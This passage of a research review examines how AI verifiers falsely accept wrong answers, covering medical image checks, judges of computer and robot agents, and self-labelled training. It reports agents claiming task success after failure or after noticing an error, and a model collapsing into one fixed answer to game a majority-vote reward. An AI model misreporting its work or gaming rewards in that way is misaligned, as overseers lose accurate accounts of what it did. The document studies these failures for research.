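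Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small nodule in the lower part of the right lung. A model places it in the upper part and then, when used as a verifier, accepts this answer. MirageCheck re-examines only accepted answers. It first has the same model answer the question again without being shown its first answer, and this time the model answers "lower part". The check then runs three steps, each in a fresh context.

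1. Contrast: the model sees the two answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "Is the nodule above or below the middle of the right lung?"
2. Measure: the model sees the image and that question but neither answer. It records what it observes, for example that the nodule is below the middle.
3. Bind: the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without any indication of which was the original candidate. It picks the answer that the observation supports. Here that is "lower part", so the system withdraws its earlier acceptance.

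The second answer only determines what to look for and does not count as a vote. In a test on two collections, treating the second answer as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%, while using the recorded observation to choose between the answers raised it to 64.3% and reduced false acceptance from 63.2% to 48.3%. The targeted observation may not account for all of the improvement, because the model also saw its separate reasoning about the question when it chose.

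Hiding information from the model reduced false acceptance less than the design might suggest. When the model could see both answers during Measure, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points. Revealing the original candidate during Bind raised it by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

### What MirageCheck gains and loses

The table compares MirageCheck with a plain verdict and with self-grounded verification, in which the model states its expectations before judging the candidate. The figures are averages over the six models and five collections, and the false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

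| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with self-grounded verification, the strongest competing method that starts without the candidate. False acceptance was lower in 29 of 30 settings and tied in the other. Balanced accuracy improved in 23 settings and fell in six, five of them on MedXpertQA, a collection of expert-level questions. The benefit varied across models, with false acceptance falling from 82% to 55% for Gemma-4 but only from 52.6% to 51.8% for MedGemma.

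However, MirageCheck nearly doubled false rejections compared with a plain verdict. Because it re-examines only accepted answers, it can reject a right answer that the verifier accepted but cannot restore one that the verifier rejected. For a generator that gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, at these average rates, MirageCheck would remove about 105 wrong answers and 101 right ones from the accepted set, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 63% to 68%. The trade-off is better for a weaker generator that gets only 400 right, where it would remove about 157 wrong answers and 68 right ones.

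On PMC-VQA, a collection where MirageCheck worked comparatively well, it reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 40.3% but raised false rejection from 14.8% to 31.4%. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% to 64.2%. When Jin and colleagues instead withdrew acceptances at random, balanced accuracy fell to 55.3%, so MirageCheck's improvement doesn't come only from accepting fewer answers. Withdrawing every acceptance that a single fresh answer contradicted gave a balanced accuracy of 58.2%.

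In that last comparison, MirageCheck withdrew far more acceptances than the simpler rule, although it is supposed to withdraw only some of the answers that a fresh attempt contradicts. Its fresh attempts must therefore have disagreed with the candidate more often, so part of its advantage may come from producing more disagreements as well as from testing them better.

MirageCheck also needs many model requests, averaging 9.17 per question. To test whether more requests alone would be enough, the researchers had the models give nine plain verdicts and took a majority vote. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. This comparison covers only 1,103 of 2,400 cases, because the rest lacked a verdict from at least one of the methods under test. Still, it shows that the nine verdicts were far from independent and mostly repeated the same mistake.

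### MirageCheck in repeated correction

Jin and colleagues then used MirageCheck as the verifier in the five-round loop, with 200 questions for each of the 30 settings. Over the five rounds, 87.7% of initially wrong answers led to at least one false acceptance with plain verdicts, compared with 42.7% with MirageCheck. Average final accuracy improved much less, from 38.6% to 41.3%. It rose in 21 settings, stayed the same in two and fell in seven.

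Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one, and the re-solving experiment had already shown that a new attempt rarely finds it. About half of the average gain in accuracy came from Qwen3-VL, the model that lost the most in the earlier loop test. On one collection, its final accuracy was 59.5% with MirageCheck and 34.0% without. Some of Qwen3-VL's improvement probably came from avoiding damage rather than correcting errors. MedGemma again gained little, and it accepted wrong answers more often on three of the five collections.

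The loop results are also hard to reconcile with the single-judgment results. Phi-4 accepted 37.6% of wrong answers on average when MirageCheck judged them once. In the loop, however, it falsely accepted at most 2.9% of its initially wrong answers on any collection, counting all five rounds. More rounds cannot lower a cumulative rate, so the loop probably applied the check differently or more strictly. This makes the reduction from 87.7% to 42.7% weaker evidence for the method.

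### Larger models and ordinary photographs

VeriMap's six models are small by current standards, and a larger verifier may well do better. In the earlier version of their paper, Jin and colleagues compared smaller and larger verifiers within four model families. The larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers in the Qwen, Gemma and MedGemma families, but not in the Lingshu family. Even where size helped, the larger verifiers still accepted a high share of wrong answers in disease classification and differential diagnosis.

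Larger models may also still judge less accurately when their own answer is wrong. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested text-only judges and found that the more capable ones were more accurate overall but lost more accuracy in those cases. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate overall than the smaller Llama-4-Scout, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found the same pattern, but also found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the bias. This is another reason to suspect that VeriMap's verifiers would have done better if the prompt had not asked for the verdict first.

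MirageCheck relies on the Measure step to report what is really in the image, and using a larger model doesn't guarantee that. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models about images without supplying the images. On average, each model confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. If an image failed to load during Measure, such a model could still return a detailed description, and the Bind step could not detect the error.

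Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so their 71% average is probably too high for everyday photographs. If the difference applies to that average, a verifier would still accept between a third and a half of its wrong answers about ordinary images. The medical results are also limited to benchmark questions answerable from the image. In a clinic, the right answer may depend on a patient's history or blood tests, which a closer look at the scan cannot supply.

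## Computer and robot agents: judges that approve too much

The verifiers in VeriMap judged one answer about one image. An agent's output is a whole run, which is a series of actions such as clicking and typing on a website. The agent's verifier receives the screenshots and actions from the run in order and has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

Users' requests are often vague. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to put the least expensive opaque phone case in a shopping cart, which doesn't specify how opaque the case must be. An agent might search for "opaque phone case", add the first result to the cart and stop. The last screenshot would show a phone case in the cart, which looks like success, but the agent never compared prices. To catch this failure, the verifier has to notice that the price comparison is missing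 from the record.

Benchmarks usually settle such questions with a short script that a person writes for each task. The script inspects the state of the environment, such as the contents of the cart, and returns a pass or a fail. This is outside information, but writing a script for every task takes a lot of work, and most everyday requests have none.

### The agent's own claim of success

Most agents end a run by declaring the task complete. This is the simplest form of self-check, and it can carry almost no information. *CURA* (2026) compares such declarations with benchmark results on 361 computer tasks. An agent using Qwen3.7-Plus completed 80.3% of the tasks, and 80.7% of its claims of success were right, so a claim barely raised the probability that it had succeeded. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, completed 31.3% of the tasks and was right in 44.9% of its claims of success. It also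 declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did. *CURA* concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but two agents with different training are too few to establish that.

Agents also trust success messages without verifying them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents said they had completed the task in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and finished without checking the order's status.

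Sometimes the agent finds an error and later claims success anyway. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an accounting task in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. About forty steps later its assessment had changed, and it later claimed success in a run that failed verification.

Asking for a separate judgment afterwards may not help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex assessed code changes that the same model had written. It gave them a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% worked.

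### Agreement bias in recorded runs

Andrade and colleagues measured this leniency for agents that use screens. They collected about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena (910 tasks on simulated shopping, classifieds and forum sites) and OSWorld (369 tasks in desktop applications). They tested 14 models from four developers as verifiers, and 28 templates for the verdict. The verifiers saw the screenshots and actions but not the agent's written reasoning. The researchers then compared the verdicts with the scripts' results.

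The main measure is failure detection, the share of failed runs that the verifier rejects (one minus the false acceptance rate). The paper's summary gives 50% as the lowest figure, but its detailed results include lower ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 34% of failures overall and 26% on VisualWebArena. The best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, detected 78%.

The table shows how the verdicts of one verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, varied with how it was run. The verifier could also answer "partial success", which counted as a rejection, in every row except the second.

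| Method | VisualWebArena: failures detected | VisualWebArena: successes accepted | OSWorld: failures detected | OSWorld: successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then verdict | 47% | 90% | 63% | 97% |
| Same, only "success" or "failure" allowed | 36% | 90% | 61% | 99% |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 48% | 92% | 62% | 97% |
| Extended reasoning | 55% | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Self-grounded verification | 71% | 84% | 81% | 92% |

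Extended reasoning improved failure detection by only 8 to 10 points. Voting over repeated verdicts barely helped, because just 48% of those verdicts were correct on failed VisualWebArena runs.

Asking the model for confidence scores didn't solve the problem either. It put 74% of them in the top tenth of the scale, which left too little variation for a statistical correction to work.

The verifiers' explanations show that a verifier can identify an error and still approve the run. In one run, the user wanted the cheapest red blanket. A verifier with detailed judging instructions noted that the agent hadn't compared prices, then approved the run because a red blanket was in the cart.

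High recall, the share of successful runs a verifier accepts, can hide how many failures it also accepts. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of successful runs, but the agent succeeded only 22% of the time. Out of 1,000 such runs, the verifier would accept 213 of the 220 successes and 289 of the 780 failures, so more than half of the runs it approved would be failures.

Easy test cases can hide the bias too. On AgentRewardBench, an earlier test of judges, 73% of the runs that the same plain verifier approved were successes, close to the best published judge's 75%. Andrade and colleagues attribute this partly to obvious failures there, such as agents stuck in loops. Their OSWorld results support this explanation. Three verifiers detected an average of 89% of failures in runs longer than 30 steps, where the agent had often strayed far from the task, but only 41% in runs of up to ten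 steps.

### Using a different model as the judge

Agreement bias also appears when a verifier judges another model's runs. The VisualWebArena agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which detected 47% of the agent's failures when it served as verifier. On the same runs, Qwen3-235B detected 47%, GPT-4.1 52%, GPT-4.1 mini 31% and GPT-5 71%. Changing the model family made little difference by itself, but using a more capable verifier helped considerably.

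A judge can also miss more of an agent's failures when the agent is more capable. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 28% of the failures of the Gemini 2.5 agent, compared with 42% for a less successful agent built on GPT-4o.

Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures by the agent that shared its model and 63% of failures by each of two weaker agents. This gap could reflect the own-error dependence in the medical experiments, or the weaker agents' failures may have been easier to spot. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar difference between two agents that did not use it, which supports the second explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two.

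### Self-grounded verification

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, has the model describe a successful run before it sees the actual one. It takes two steps, which they write as conditional probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, the first is

k̂ = g(∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, τ_part, C, q))

Here q is the task, C is the instructions, and τ_part is a small part of the run, in practice the opening screenshot. Each yᵢ is a piece of text that the model writes, and its probability depends on the text so far and on those three inputs. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and g selects one such text as k̂, the description of how people usually do this kind of task.

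The second step produces the verdict:

r = h(∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, q, τ_full, C, k̂))

The model now receives the full run, τ_full, along with its own description. The function h scores the resulting text as 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An ordinary verifier uses the same expression without k̂.

For the phone case, the model might first write that a shopper would open the right category, filter for opaque cases, sort them by price and add the cheapest to the cart. When it then reads the record, the missing price comparison is easy to detect. In a real example from the paper, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. It added the first search result to the cart, and the plain verifier approved. The self-grounded verifier flagged that the agent had not checked the packaging for the word or sorted the results by price.

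Most of the benefit comes from keeping the two steps separate. When the model wrote the description and the verdict in one response, with the run already in view, failure detection on VisualWebArena was 49%, compared with 71% for the two-step version. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model working in one step fits its description to what the agent did. Descriptions written by Qwen3-VL or GPT-5 worked about as well as the verifier's own. Giving a plain verifier a web-search tool didn't help.

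GPT-4.1 mini gained the most across both benchmarks, with failure detection rising from 40% to 65% and accuracy from 60% to 74%. GPT-5 gained less, with failure detection rising from 78% to 87% and accuracy from 81% to 86%.

If the model fails to see a piece of evidence, the method cannot supply it. In one task, the agent and the self-grounded verifier both miscounted the objects in a picture, and the verifier approved the run.

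### Effects on task completion

Andrade and colleagues also let the verifier intervene while agents were working. On VisualWebArena, it checked each run when the agent reported that it had finished, and on OSWorld, it checked every five steps. If the verifier rejected the work, the agent received written feedback and continued.

In robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks, a robot arm had to insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. The self-grounded version predicted how the scene should look at a given moment and compared this with the camera image. If the two didn't match, the robot replanned its movements.

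| Tasks completed | Agent alone | With plain verifier | With self-grounded verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| robomimic tool hanging | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The robot result comes from 50 attempts per condition, so the 8-point gain is four extra successes. The web result is more solid, although the paper elsewhere gives the unaided agent's score as 47%, which would reduce the gain to 7 points. The paper also reports a 20-point lead over the previous best VisualWebArena system, but the unaided agent accounts for more than half of that. Part of the unaided agent's lead came from repairs to the benchmark software, which raised its score from 41% to 47%.

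In another test, the agent tried each task several times and reflected on the verdict between attempts. When the model judged the attempts itself, using self-grounded verification, the agent's success rate rose by up to 10 points. Verdicts from the scripts, a reliable outside source, raised it by up to 21 points, about twice as much.

### Good runs rejected and faulty scripts

Self-grounded verification also rejects more of the successful runs. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 84% of successful runs with it and 90% without it. Using self-grounded verification during web tasks took 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for a plain verifier.

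Most wrongful rejections did not cause the task to fail, because the agent could do extra checks and still finish. The verifier rejected a good run in 7.4% of VisualWebArena tasks, and about one in nine of those tasks ended in failure. In one of the failures, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to compare them.

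Some apparent mistakes by the verifier are really errors in the scripts. The original VisualWebArena scripts passed only 58% of the runs that people had labelled successful. Some scripts required steps that the task never mentioned, such as opening the chosen item's page, and others misread punctuation or number formats. A few passed agents that had done almost nothing. Andrade and colleagues corrected the clear errors before testing their verifiers, and the revised scripts passed 92% of the successful runs and none of the failed ones.

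OSWorld has similar problems. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of a later version, in which two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly failed 34 runs by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. One script checked only column C of a spreadsheet, but the agent had added the required column at D. The audit found no runs that the scripts had wrongly passed. When a script wrongly fails a run, a verifier that correctly approves it looks too lenient. These errors probably explain only part of the bias, because in the OSWorld experiment by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved roughly 100 runs that the scripts had failed.

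Scripts can also hide agreement bias by passing a lucky guess. One task asked for the location given in a particular classified advert. The agent guessed correctly without opening the advert, so the script passed the run. The verifier approved it too, on the grounds that the location appeared on a page the agent had never visited.

### Newer judges and human labels

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided the scripts' errors by having three people label each of 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. A correct answer still counted as a failure if the agent had neither obtained nor checked it through the environment.

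Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges, at 89.7%, and detected 88.9% of failures. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 difficult runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed about. Across all judges, wrongful approvals outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one, and about two to one among the strongest. Not every judge was lenient, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 87% of failures but accepted only 81% of successes.

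Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's account of its work. Removing the written reasoning and action descriptions reduced the judge's accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which of the last few screenshots it saw altered accuracy by less than half a point. A confident closing statement can therefore mislead a judge, but this can't fully explain the leniency, because the verifiers Andrade and colleagues tested were too lenient even without seeing the agent's reasoning.

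A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to misjudge the same runs.

Better-organised checks have reduced wrongful approvals further. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system that writes success criteria from the task alone, then judges the run using the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. Like Andrade and colleagues, they found that a model that writes and applies the criteria in one step tends to tailor them to the agent's behaviour. The system in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) also derives criteria for each task before it assigns a reward.

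Rosset and colleagues' system wrongly approved 1% of failed runs in one human-labelled set and 8% in another. The 8% is the better guide to new tasks, because they had refined the system's design on the first set. In both sets, it rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

Rosset and colleagues credit the design more than the underlying model, GPT-5.2. But when they put GPT-5.2 into an older judge, its wrongful approvals on the first set fell from 45% to 10%. The newer design's main advantage over the upgraded judge on that set was that it rejected fewer good runs, 32% compared with 44%.

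Human reviewers also missed failures. After seeing this system's verdict and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have made some of these changes out of deference to the system, but the results suggest that a verifier can help a person who still makes the final decision.

Even an ordinary vision-language model can judge well when people have already specified what to look for. *WindowsWorld* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-Plus judge 518 intermediate checkpoints from 100 desktop tasks. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model wrongly approved checkpoints mainly when the action history suggested success but another window hid the actual state of the screen.

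### Robots and evidence the camera misses

Robot tasks make hidden evidence a larger problem, because success may depend on whether two parts are touching or locked together. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The models did well when success was visible in an object's movement. On assembly tasks that depended on contact, no model exceeded 60% balanced accuracy, and the models tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. Cropping the video to the relevant area improved the best model by only 2.4 points.

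Models that judge robots also make errors that people would easily catch. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robot work, giving full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. The model also gave only two points out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

A stricter threshold can reduce wrongful approvals. In *VLAW* (2026), a judge fine-tuned on robot videos approved too many failed runs when asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers instead accepted a run only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a small test. This internal probability may vary more usefully than the confidence scores that Andrade and colleagues asked their verifier to write out. But a threshold changes only how much evidence the judge requires, so it cannot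 reveal a loose connection that the camera doesn't show.

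## Training on labels the model makes itself

In self-evolving training, a model learns from judgments of its own answers, whereas most of the judges in the agent experiments assessed another model's work. The model writes questions about unlabelled images, answers them, and trains on the answers it settles on. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the model also writes code to draw the images instead of using existing ones.

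*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, which starts with two copies of one vision-language model. One copy, the questioner, writes questions about an image. The other, the reasoner, answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. In each round, the questioner first learns to write harder questions, and then the reasoner learns to match the pseudo-labels.

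The questioner's reward depends on c, the share of the reasoner's answers that match the most common one:

uncertainty reward = 1 − |2c − 1|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and falls to 0 when they all agree. A penalty discourages near-duplicate questions. The system then discards questions with c below 0.25 or above 0.75, on the grounds that the reasoner would learn little from them. But Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* that a majority vote is least reliable on the uncertain questions this reward favours.

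### How one wrong vote changes the model

VisPlay trains both copies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's answers to the same question with each other. The model writes a group of answers, each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

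Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. One further term limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer, and another penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

Heakl and colleagues give the example of a photograph with one mug in it. The model answers "2" three times and "1" twice. The majority vote makes "2" the pseudo-label, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each right answer gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −1.22. Using the true label would reverse the signs.

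| Answer | Times given | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" (wrong) | 3 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| "1" (right) | 2 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

Training pushes each right answer down more strongly than it pushes each wrong one up, because the right answers are in the minority. If only one answer in a group of eight were right and the other seven agreed on a wrong one, the right answer would get an advantage of −2.65. The rarer a right answer is, the harder this kind of training suppresses it. When all the answers agree, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

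Occasional wrong rewards average out within a group only if the errors are independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to text-only mathematics problems. The verifier used fixed rules to compare each answer with the known one. Xin estimated the correlation between verifier errors in the same group at 0.530, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530), or 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was strong for fractions and square roots, and close to zero for answers that differed only in how they wrote a unit.

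This figure needs caution because, as Xin acknowledges, some questions are harder than others, which would also make errors cluster. The calculation also used the rules' own verdicts, not the human labels that Xin collected for 5,556 answers, so it may reflect the model's wrong answers as well as the verifier's mistakes. With a majority vote, however, the errors in a group are necessarily linked because all the rewards come from one pseudo-label. In the mug example, all five rewards are wrong.

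### Rewarding partial agreement

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, found that an all-or-nothing vote made training unstable because a model's early answers about images vary so much. Their system also has one role that writes questions and another that answers each one five times, but it rewards each answer according to the share of the five that agree with it. In the simplest version, "2" would earn 0.6 in the mug example and "1" would earn 0.4, so the right answer gets some credit but still less than the wrong one. Thawakar and colleagues report gains of about 2 to 3 percentage points on visual mathematics for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

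Solutions can also reach the same answer through different reasoning. *IREASONER* (Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha, 2026) therefore adds a reward for the reasoning behind an answer. The system splits each written solution into steps and converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then compares each list with the average for the same step among the solutions that reached the majority answer. Early steps count for more, because they usually describe the image.

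The combined reward raised the score on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, from 43.8 to 45.9. It did slightly worse than EvoLMM on ChartQA (85.8 against 86.7). Rewarding similar steps alone changed the MathVerse score by only 0.1 points and slightly lowered the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Similar reasoning is weak evidence of accurate reasoning. If all three wrong solutions in the mug example begin by describing two mugs, that similarity raises their reward.

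### Pseudo-labels over several rounds

He and colleagues used another model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate how many of VisPlay's pseudo-labels were correct in each of three rounds. The questioner wrote questions about the same 200 images each time. The table also shows how often the original model and the final reasoner answered each set of questions correctly.

| Questions from | Pseudo-labels correct | Original model correct | Final reasoner correct |
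|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 72% | 39% | 49% |
| Round 2 | 65% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Round 3 | 61% | 36% | 45% |

The reasoner became more accurate on all three sets even though its labels were getting worse. He and colleagues attribute the decline in the labels to harder questions, which is partly right. The original model never changed, so its fall from 39% to 36% shows that the questions became harder, but the labels lost 11 points over the same rounds. Some of that difference could be chance, since the sample was only 200 images, or mistakes by ChatGLM-Flash. He and colleagues list the lack of a definitive check on self-generated data as a limitation and leave preventing the accumulation of errors to future work.

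Text-only systems show the same decline. Heakl and colleagues report that pseudo-label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% in *R-Zero* (2025), which trains a language model on questions it writes itself. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35% over five rounds. A second labelling method, in which the model corrects its answers independently, remained much more accurate than the vote, but its accuracy also fell. *AERO* likewise cites increasingly difficult questions as a cause.

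The decline isn't inevitable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels for mathematics problems became more accurate over three rounds, even as the selected problems became harder. The system it describes starts with a small set of problems with known answers, outside information that VisPlay lacks.

Test accuracy can also rise for more than three rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model without labels on questions about satellite images, and its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds before levelling off. The model improved further when the researchers supplied new data. Scores on a test with known answers can show that a model has improved overall, but not which of the new labels are wrong.

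### Reading the benchmark gains

VisPlay's headline results look far better than its label accuracy would suggest. VisPlay (He et al.) reports that the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.4 to 48.6 for the 7B version and from 43.6 to 45.7 for MiMo-VL-7B. These averages don't all match the individual scores in the same table. For MiMo-VL, the seven scores average 52.4 before training and 51.3 after, a small decline.

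One benchmark also accounts for much of the improvement. On HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions, the 3B model went from 33% to 91%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the starting figure suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in a usable form. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 9,000 examples, mainly to teach it an answer format. Its HallusionBench score rose from 41% to 68% before any reinforcement learning. Those examples had correct answers, so they may have taught more than format, but some of VisPlay's gain probably also comes from learning the format.

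He and colleagues also compared VisPlay with GRPO training on human-labelled answers. The reported averages are close. The 3B model averaged 47.3 with VisPlay and 47.1 with human labels, and the 7B model averaged 48.6 and 50.7. Without HallusionBench, the 7B model averaged 42.9 with VisPlay and 48.0 with human labels, so the pseudo-labels were a weaker substitute for human ones than they appear from the overall averages.

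### From drift to collapse

Longer training can destroy a model that at first seems to be improving. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of text-only problems, rewarding answers that matched either the model's own majority answer or the true one. They tested both versions on competition problems outside the training data. At its peak, the version trained on majority answers was roughly twice as accurate as the original model, whichever collection they used. On two of the three collections, it did about as well as the version trained on true answers.

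The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 difficult problems. Majority-vote training kept pace with training on true answers for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about three-quarters of the accuracy that true answers eventually produced. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve. A similar collapse occurred on one of the other collections when the researchers made more than two training passes through it.

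After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is an ideal strategy for earning the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority.

VisPlay's filter offers some protection against this extreme. If a model always agreed with itself, c would be 1 on every question, and the system would discard every question. But the filter does not remove a wrong answer that wins 60% of the vote.

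During the collapse, the model's reward jumped and its outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. People could watch for both signs without labels. To stop training near peak accuracy, however, Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. The model's own reward can't be used for this because it rose as accuracy fell.

### Letting a program work out the answer

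Heakl and colleagues' system, VQS, replaces the vote with a calculation. The model still reads the image, but a conventional program writes the question and computes the answer.

1. The model, acting as a parser, turns the image into a structured record. For a photograph, the record lists objects, their attributes and positions, and how they relate to each other. For a chart, it lists the values, and for a diagram, the labelled parts and the arrows between them.
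2. A program reads the record, fills in a question template and computes the answer. Heakl and colleagues wrote 70 families of these programs by hand. The model then rewrites the question in more natural language.
3. The same model, now acting as a checker, judges each fact the program used as a separate yes-or-no claim.
4. A second copy of the model, the solver, trains on the surviving questions with GRPO. Most of its reward comes from matching the computed answer.

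In one example, the model recorded 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States from an infographic. The program generated a question about how much higher China's figure was and calculated the answer, 994. The checker confirmed both values.

A question must pass three filters before it enters the training data. In the fact check, the checker must confirm every claim behind the answer. The blind gate has the model guess the answer four times without the image and discards the question if more than half of the guesses are right. The difficulty band removes questions that the solver gets right in all of eight attempts or in none, since they provide no training signal for GRPO.

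The programs supply outside information about how to count, subtract and compare, but every claim about the image still comes from the model. Like MirageCheck in the medical experiments, VQS prompts the model for a specific observation rather than a judgment of whether a final answer is right.

Checking facts one at a time can miss errors caused by what the record leaves out. In another example, the program added up the three highest values in a chart of GDP percentages and got 14.4. The checker read three of the values differently from the parser, so the system dropped the question. But the record also stopped at 2023, while the chart continued to 2030 with higher values, and no claim covered the missing years. If the parser had read the earlier values correctly, the wrong total could have passed the check.

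### How many labels were right

Human raters compared answers from VQS with majority-vote answers and with answers chosen by a model judge. They used 500 questions, split equally among photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. The solver answered each question five times for the vote, and the judge chose from the same five answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the two percentages.

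| Source of label | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |

VQS discarded more questions, yet it produced about as many right labels as the vote and only a fifth as many wrong ones. Part of its accuracy advantage may come from being more selective. The vote kept an answer if it had more than 30% support, so two matching answers out of five were enough. A stricter vote would probably have been more accurate, but it would have kept fewer right labels.

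The rewritten questions seem to be a minor source of error. In a separate check of 437 questions, the final wording matched what the program had computed at least 99% of the time. The largest model made four errors, each time swapping two years in a comparison, which made the stored answer wrong.

### What the solver gained

Heakl and colleagues then trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL with VQS and with five earlier methods. The table shows changes in the average score over ten benchmarks for VQS and four of the earlier methods. VISE, the strongest earlier method, rewards a model for locating the same object after a known change to the image, such as a rotation.

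| Method | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

VisPlay's large gains on the older Qwen models almost disappeared here. The researchers may have tuned VisPlay less carefully than their own method, but the small gains also fit the suspicion that VisPlay's original results partly reflected answer format.

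VQS's gains were uneven across benchmarks. Two of the ten, MMMU and ScienceQA, accounted for about half of the total gain for the 2B model and two-thirds of it for the 4B model. VQS also improved models from three other families, by 1.5 to 1.8 points on average.

Scores rose by 7.4 points on questions about the difference between two chart values and by 5.8 on questions about following arrows in a diagram. They barely changed on questions about whether an object is present (−0.2) or what attribute it has (+0.4). Heakl and colleagues suggest that the original model already answered these simple questions reliably. The pattern also fits what the programs contribute, which is correct reasoning over several facts but no new information about what is in the image.

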